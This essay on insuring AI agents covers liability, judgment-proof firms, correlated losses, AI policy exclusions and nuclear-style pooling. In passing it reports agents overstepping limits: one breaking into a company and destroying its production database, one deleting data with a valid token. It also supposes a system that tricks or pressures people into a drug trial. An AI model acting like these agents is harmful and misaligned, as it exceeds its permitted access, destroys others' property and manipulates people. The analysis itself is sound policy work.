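Suppose a firm with $20 million in assets runs an agent that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $20,000, because it can't lose more than its $20 million. A precaution costing $100,000 a year would halve the chance. That would be worth $250,000 a year to society but only $10,000 to the firm, so the firm won't buy it.

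The firm may also keep running an agent that it should switch off. Even with the precaution, the agent costs society $350,000 a year ($100,000 for the precaution and $250,000 in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it earns more than that. But if the firm skips the precaution, it profits whenever the agent earns more than $20,000 a year.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the firm would need $200 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence it would need $100 million, because taking due care removes its liability entirely, while under strict liability the precaution only makes liability less likely. This firm has $20 million, so it skips the precaution under either rule.

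The firm probably won't buy much insurance either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $500,000 a year, and $480,000 of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave its victims to bear. Firms therefore have less reason to insure against a disaster when they could pay for only a small part of the harm.

### What an insurer can do

An insurer that has promised to pay $500 million has a reason to find out how likely the disaster is. If it can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, it can charge $250,000 a year if the firm has and $500,000 if it hasn't. The firm then saves $250,000 in premiums by spending $100,000 on the precaution. The insurer can afford the promise because it pools premiums from many customers, and few of them should have a disaster in the same year.

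*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other ways insurers reduce losses. They have customers pay part of each claim, monitor them, require safety practices as a condition of cover, and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. An insurer of the billing agent could require backups with a second provider and a limit on total refunds, and send someone to test both.

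Insurance can also make a firm less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured firm would gain nothing from taking it. The firm might skip even a $5,000 version of the precaution, which it would have bought when its own $20 million was at stake. Shavell thought insurers could check equipment more easily than behaviour. Similarly, an insurer can test a refund limit in an afternoon but will struggle to find out whether reviewers read what they approve.

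### Why rare agent failures strain insurance

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few claims have involved AI agents. A pilot without failures can't fill that gap because it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while they were still collecting data on claims. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell, and they can charge more when an agent is hard to evaluate. That is true, but a cautious price could be many times the expected loss, and the owner of a safe agent might decide not to buy the insurance.

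Correlated losses are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one above. If their agents fail independently, the insurer should expect an average of one $500 million claim a year. If it can pay $2 billion in a year, it would run short about once in 270 years. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and one flaw makes every agent fail together. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer now has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $500 billion at once. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

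At that point the insurer is judgment-proof too. It can lose only its $2 billion, so its expected loss is $2 million a year, or $2,000 per customer. A reckless insurer could sell cover for $2,000 when the fair price is $500,000, and report a profit every year until a large loss bankrupted it. At that price, its customers would get almost no discount for taking the precaution. Regulators require insurers to hold capital partly to prevent this, but the regulators would first have to recognise that the losses are correlated.

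According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He worried instead about a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. Attackers can also cause many claims at once. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, describes an agent that broke into a company through an old flaw and unchanged passwords, then destroyed its production database. Many other companies have the same weaknesses, and repeating the attack costs little more than running the agent.

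### Which policy pays

A company may have several policies and still find that none of them clearly covers what its agent did.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, and some claims such as defamation | Most agent failures destroy data or lose money |
| Cyber | Breaches of security, such as unauthorised access | The agent may have used a valid password, with no attacker |
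| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that the company's work was careless or broke a contract | The customer may have to show that the company did something wrong |
| Directors and officers | Claims that directors mismanaged or misled | It doesn't cover the lost data itself |

Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece by a company founder, uses PocketOS to illustrate a problem with cyber insurance. The agent's token was valid and nobody had broken in, so there may have been no insured event. Crane could have argued that he never gave the agent the token. Coverage would depend on whether "unauthorised" referred to the token itself or to the agent's use of it.

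When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the victim is in a better position to claim on insurance than the agent's owner. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or software. A company like Hugging Face could therefore have a good claim on its own policy. The agent's owner may not, because its cyber policy won't automatically cover harm to others. Many policies also exclude deliberate acts. Stewarts suggests the owner argue that only humans have intentions, so an agent's attack can't count as its owner's deliberate wrong.

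Even an insurer that accepts a claim may dispute how many events it covers. Suppose the billing company had a policy for mistaken payments that required the company to bear the first $10,000 of each event. The insurer would pay $297,500 if the 4,100 wrong refunds of $75 counted as one event, but nothing if each refund counted as a separate event. In a larger disaster, the company might prefer that the losses count as many events, because policies usually limit the payment for each one.

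### The market in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley's wording would exclude any claim that resulted from using AI in any form. AI Central reports that AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions yet.

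ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for much of the American market, then introduced standard exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it probably includes most coding agents.

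It is unclear how many customers have lost cover. The Information reported in April that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But an insurer allowed to use an exclusion might not put it in every policy. Artzt and deVadoss wrote in July that most large insurers had adopted the ISO wording or something broader, while Insurance News reported in August that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of adoption. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that traditional policies still cover many AI losses.

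The ISO forms would have made little difference to PocketOS, because general liability insurance isn't the obvious policy for lost data. Cyber insurance matters more for such failures, and some leading insurers have added wording to their cyber policies that expressly covers AI. But the amount covered can be small. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. With that limit, the billing company would recover a tenth of its database loss. Some insurers also exclude any single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

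Specialist insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* names Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose cover includes false outputs and models that perform worse than expected. A buyer should check how such a policy measures performance. If it pays only when the average error rate rises, it won't cover one deleted database among a million successful tasks.

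Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before offering cover and avoids covering medical diagnosis and mental health. The same story cites a Deloitte projection that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032. Munich Re estimates that cyber insurance was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

### Certificates backed by insurers

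Armilla also checks whether a customer follows international standards for managing risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combines insurance with its own standard for agents, AIUC-1.

Insurers have supported safety testing for more than a century. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety. Weil contrasts these arrangements with recent proposals under which AI developers would choose and pay licensed private bodies to certify them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such bodies. A developer could look for the most lenient one, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage.

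This is a good reason to trust an insurer's judgement about common failures, but a weaker one for rare failures. An insurer that certifies an agent too generously may earn premiums for years before a one-in-a-million failure reveals the mistake, and if the loss is big enough, the insurer won't be able to pay. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, so he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

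### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

The firm with $20 million won't buy $500 million of insurance unless it has to. A government could require the firm to buy insurance before using the agent, as most American states do for drivers. It could also require the firm to hold a minimum amount of capital, so that the firm has more to lose. The table shows how much the $100,000 precaution is worth to the firm under each rule. The last three rows assume strict liability.

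| Rule | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $10,000 | No |
| Negligence alone | $20,000 | No |
| $500 million of insurance; the insurer can check the precaution | $250,000 | Yes |
| $500 million of insurance; the insurer can't check it | Nothing | No |
| $250 million of capital | $125,000 | Yes, if it can raise another $230 million |

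The capital rule works even when nobody can inspect the firm, but it would shut out most small companies, including careful ones. If the agent earned $1 million a year, it would be well worth its $350,000 cost to society, yet the firm couldn't run it. A small company can afford insurance more easily because it pays a premium instead of finding the whole sum.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that requiring insurance is better when insurers can observe how much care policyholders take, and that requiring capital may be better when they can't. He also showed that a compulsory premium can exclude people who don't have the money in advance, even if their activity is worthwhile. A government can reduce this problem by requiring less than full cover. If the firm had to insure only $250 million, the precaution would still cut its premium by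 $125,000, enough to make the precaution worth buying.

Weil argues that companies that can't afford the premium are probably creating more risk than their product is worth. That argument depends on accurate premiums, and with so little data, a high premium may only mean that the insurer doesn't understand the agent. A start-up also has less money than Google to prove that its agent is safe. A fairer rule would require insurance only for agents that can do very large damage, and would let a company reduce the required amount by limiting what its agent can access.

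Insurance would help the largest developers mostly by bringing in an inspector who is less optimistic than their founders and isn't competing for market share. The payout matters less to them. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions.

Trout and Weil disagree about whether insurers should compete. Weil expects competition to make prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. Trout cites cases in which competing insurers charged too little to win customers, and would prefer one specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Competition probably does make prices accurate for frequent losses, because mistakes show up within a year or two. For a disaster that happens once in decades, the insurer with the lowest price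 may be the one that has studied the risk least. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the article.

Compulsory insurance also has a cost for the people it protects. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive for them that the added cost outweighs the gain in safety. The objection is stronger for customers, who can end up paying through higher prices, than for strangers whose systems an agent attacks.

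### The nuclear model

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would offer unlimited cover for an accident. The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a system that makes the reactor's operator strictly liable and sends all claims to that operator, a rule known as channelling. Private insurance pays first. If that isn't enough, every licensed reactor's owner contributes to an industry pool, even if its own reactor wasn't involved in the accident. The law also limits the industry's total liability, and the federal government backs the scheme.

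With channelling, victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a parts supplier was at fault. It also gives one company a reason to watch the whole system. For AI, claims would probably go to the developer, as Trout recommends for a narrow class of catastrophes. Channelling would work badly for everyday failures, because deployers would have less reason to take precautions.

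A pool that shares large losses gives developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose ten developers each carry $1 billion of insurance and agree to split any larger loss equally. If one causes $15 billion of harm, its insurer pays the first $1 billion and each developer pays $1.4 billion. The other nine would therefore want to know about a rival's careless testing before it led to harm. But the careless developer also pays only a tenth of the shared loss, so one rich enough to pay more would have less reason to be careful than if it had to pay alone. Charging riskier members more would reduce this problem.

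In the nuclear scheme, the government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator couldn't reduce its fee by running the plant more safely (Trout, 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*). Flat prices make careful firms subsidise risky ones. If our firm shared a scheme with another whose chance of disaster was a tenth as high, fair premiums for $500 million of cover would be $500,000 for our firm and $50,000 for the other. A flat premium of $275,000 would make the safer firm pay $225,000 a year towards our firm's risk.

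Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers to cover, and set the fees using a regular survey of experts. The survey would reward answers that prove more common than the experts predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. Developers would take part, but the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The method needs more testing, as Trout acknowledges, and honest experts could still agree on a wrong estimate.

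A public backstop may be unavoidable for the largest losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no group of insurers could pay. But limiting a company's liability brings back the judgment-proof problem, since the company can again ignore harm above the limit. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejected the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for this reason. He argued that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can replace the missing incentive with rules, but that nobody yet has such rules for the most capable AI. He has since supported a public backstop and loss-sharing among developers, alongside other measures to keep developers careful.

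### Punitive damages for warning signs

Weil also proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes harm that is small enough to pay for, but the way it happened suggests it could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. Weil calls this a near miss, but unlike the near misses that companies count internally, somebody has been hurt and can sue.

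His example is a system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred would receive another $20 million. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one.

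American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed the compensation. Here the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but that legislation would be quicker and would give companies notice.

The award would also depend on a risk that nobody can measure. If the jury believed an expert who put it at 0.02%, the developer would owe $200 million instead of $2 billion. Trout expects such estimates to be erratic, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair defence of making estimates, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, whereas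 a mistaken $2 billion verdict could bankrupt the company.

The proposal also works only if warning signs are common. If a system this dangerous led to a successful lawsuit only half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion to have the same effect. A firm with $20 million would ignore either figure unless it had to carry insurance. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might work to eliminate the warning signs without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would reserve the largest awards for cases where preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

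Developers might also stop looking for warning signs, or settle with victims quietly. The Danish air traffic controllers reported far more mistakes once the law protected them, and a $2 billion penalty would discourage companies from reporting theirs. Legislators could greatly reduce the penalty for a developer that finds the problem itself and reports it promptly, so that hiding the problem would cost more than reporting it.
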